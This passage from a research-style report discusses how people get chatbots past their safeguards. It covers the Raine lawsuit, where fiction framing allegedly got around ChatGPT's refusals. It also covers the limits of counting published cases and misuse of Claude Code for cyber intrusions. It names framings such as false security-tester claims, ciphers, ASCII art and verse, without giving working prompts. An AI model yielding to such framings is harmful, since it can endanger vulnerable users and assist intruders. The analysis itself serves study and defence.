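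OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's filing also lists "misuse" and "unauthorized use" among the possible causes. All Global News reports that OpenAI also argues he broke the terms of service by circumventing the safeguards. If that report is right, both sides say he got around the safeguards, and they mainly dispute responsibility and cause.

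OpenAI says the complaint quoted his chats selectively, and it has submitted the transcripts to the court under seal. The public therefore can't check how often he presented a request as fiction, how often ChatGPT still declined, or what it said when he didn't use that framing. They can't infer this from the figure of 100 either, because a chatbot can often recommend help and still give harmful answers at other times.

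The prompts in the fiction experiments contained little or no information about the user. Raine used ChatGPT for about nine months, so earlier messages could have contained signs that a request was not only for a story. If the allegation is true, the problem may have been less a failure to recognize fiction than a failure to use information the model already had.

No court appears to have decided the Raines' claims as of early December 2026. Others have since sued OpenAI, including the Florida Attorney General in June (*Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, Complaint*, 2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), whose lawyers also represent the Raines, announced three more suits. A trial could make more of the evidence public.

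### Why cases do not give success rates

A documented case can show that someone used a framing and that the model then helped. The number of such cases says little about how well the framing works. If N people try it, it succeeds for a share s of them, and someone discovers and publishes a share d of the successes, the expected number of published cases is

N × s × d.

Suppose that 1,000 people falsely claim to be security testers and 2% succeed, while 50 people use a cipher and 10% succeed. If one success in five becomes public, readers will see four cases of the false claim and one of the cipher. The false claim will look more effective, although the cipher's success rate was five times as high.

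The share of real uses that becomes public probably also differs between framings. A cipher stands out in a company's logs more than a past-tense question, which looks like an interest in history.

Companies have data that could give a better record of real use. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It sorted 13,873 observed actions by attack technique, which shows what the users wanted done but not how they justified it. If Anthropic also recorded each framing and whether Claude refused, it could report how often a claim to be doing security testing, for example, failed among the users it caught.

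Guru and colleagues also found that 80% of these users had misused Claude Code. Many of them therefore wanted a model to carry out work, while most of the rewording experiments asked for a single written answer. An experiment closer to real cyber misuse would give the model a long series of tasks and test whether one false claim at the start affected all of them.

The records overlap with the laboratory findings. False purposes appear in both intrusions, and fiction appears in the shared prompts of 2023 and in the Raines' allegation. But the published accounts of the operations described here mention no ASCII art, ciphers or verse. Companies may leave out such details to avoid helping imitators, so the omission doesn't prove that nobody used these methods. Such cases are probably rare, though, because an intruder who needs a model to run thousands of commands would have to keep disguising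 words, while a single claim to be a security tester can cover a whole session.
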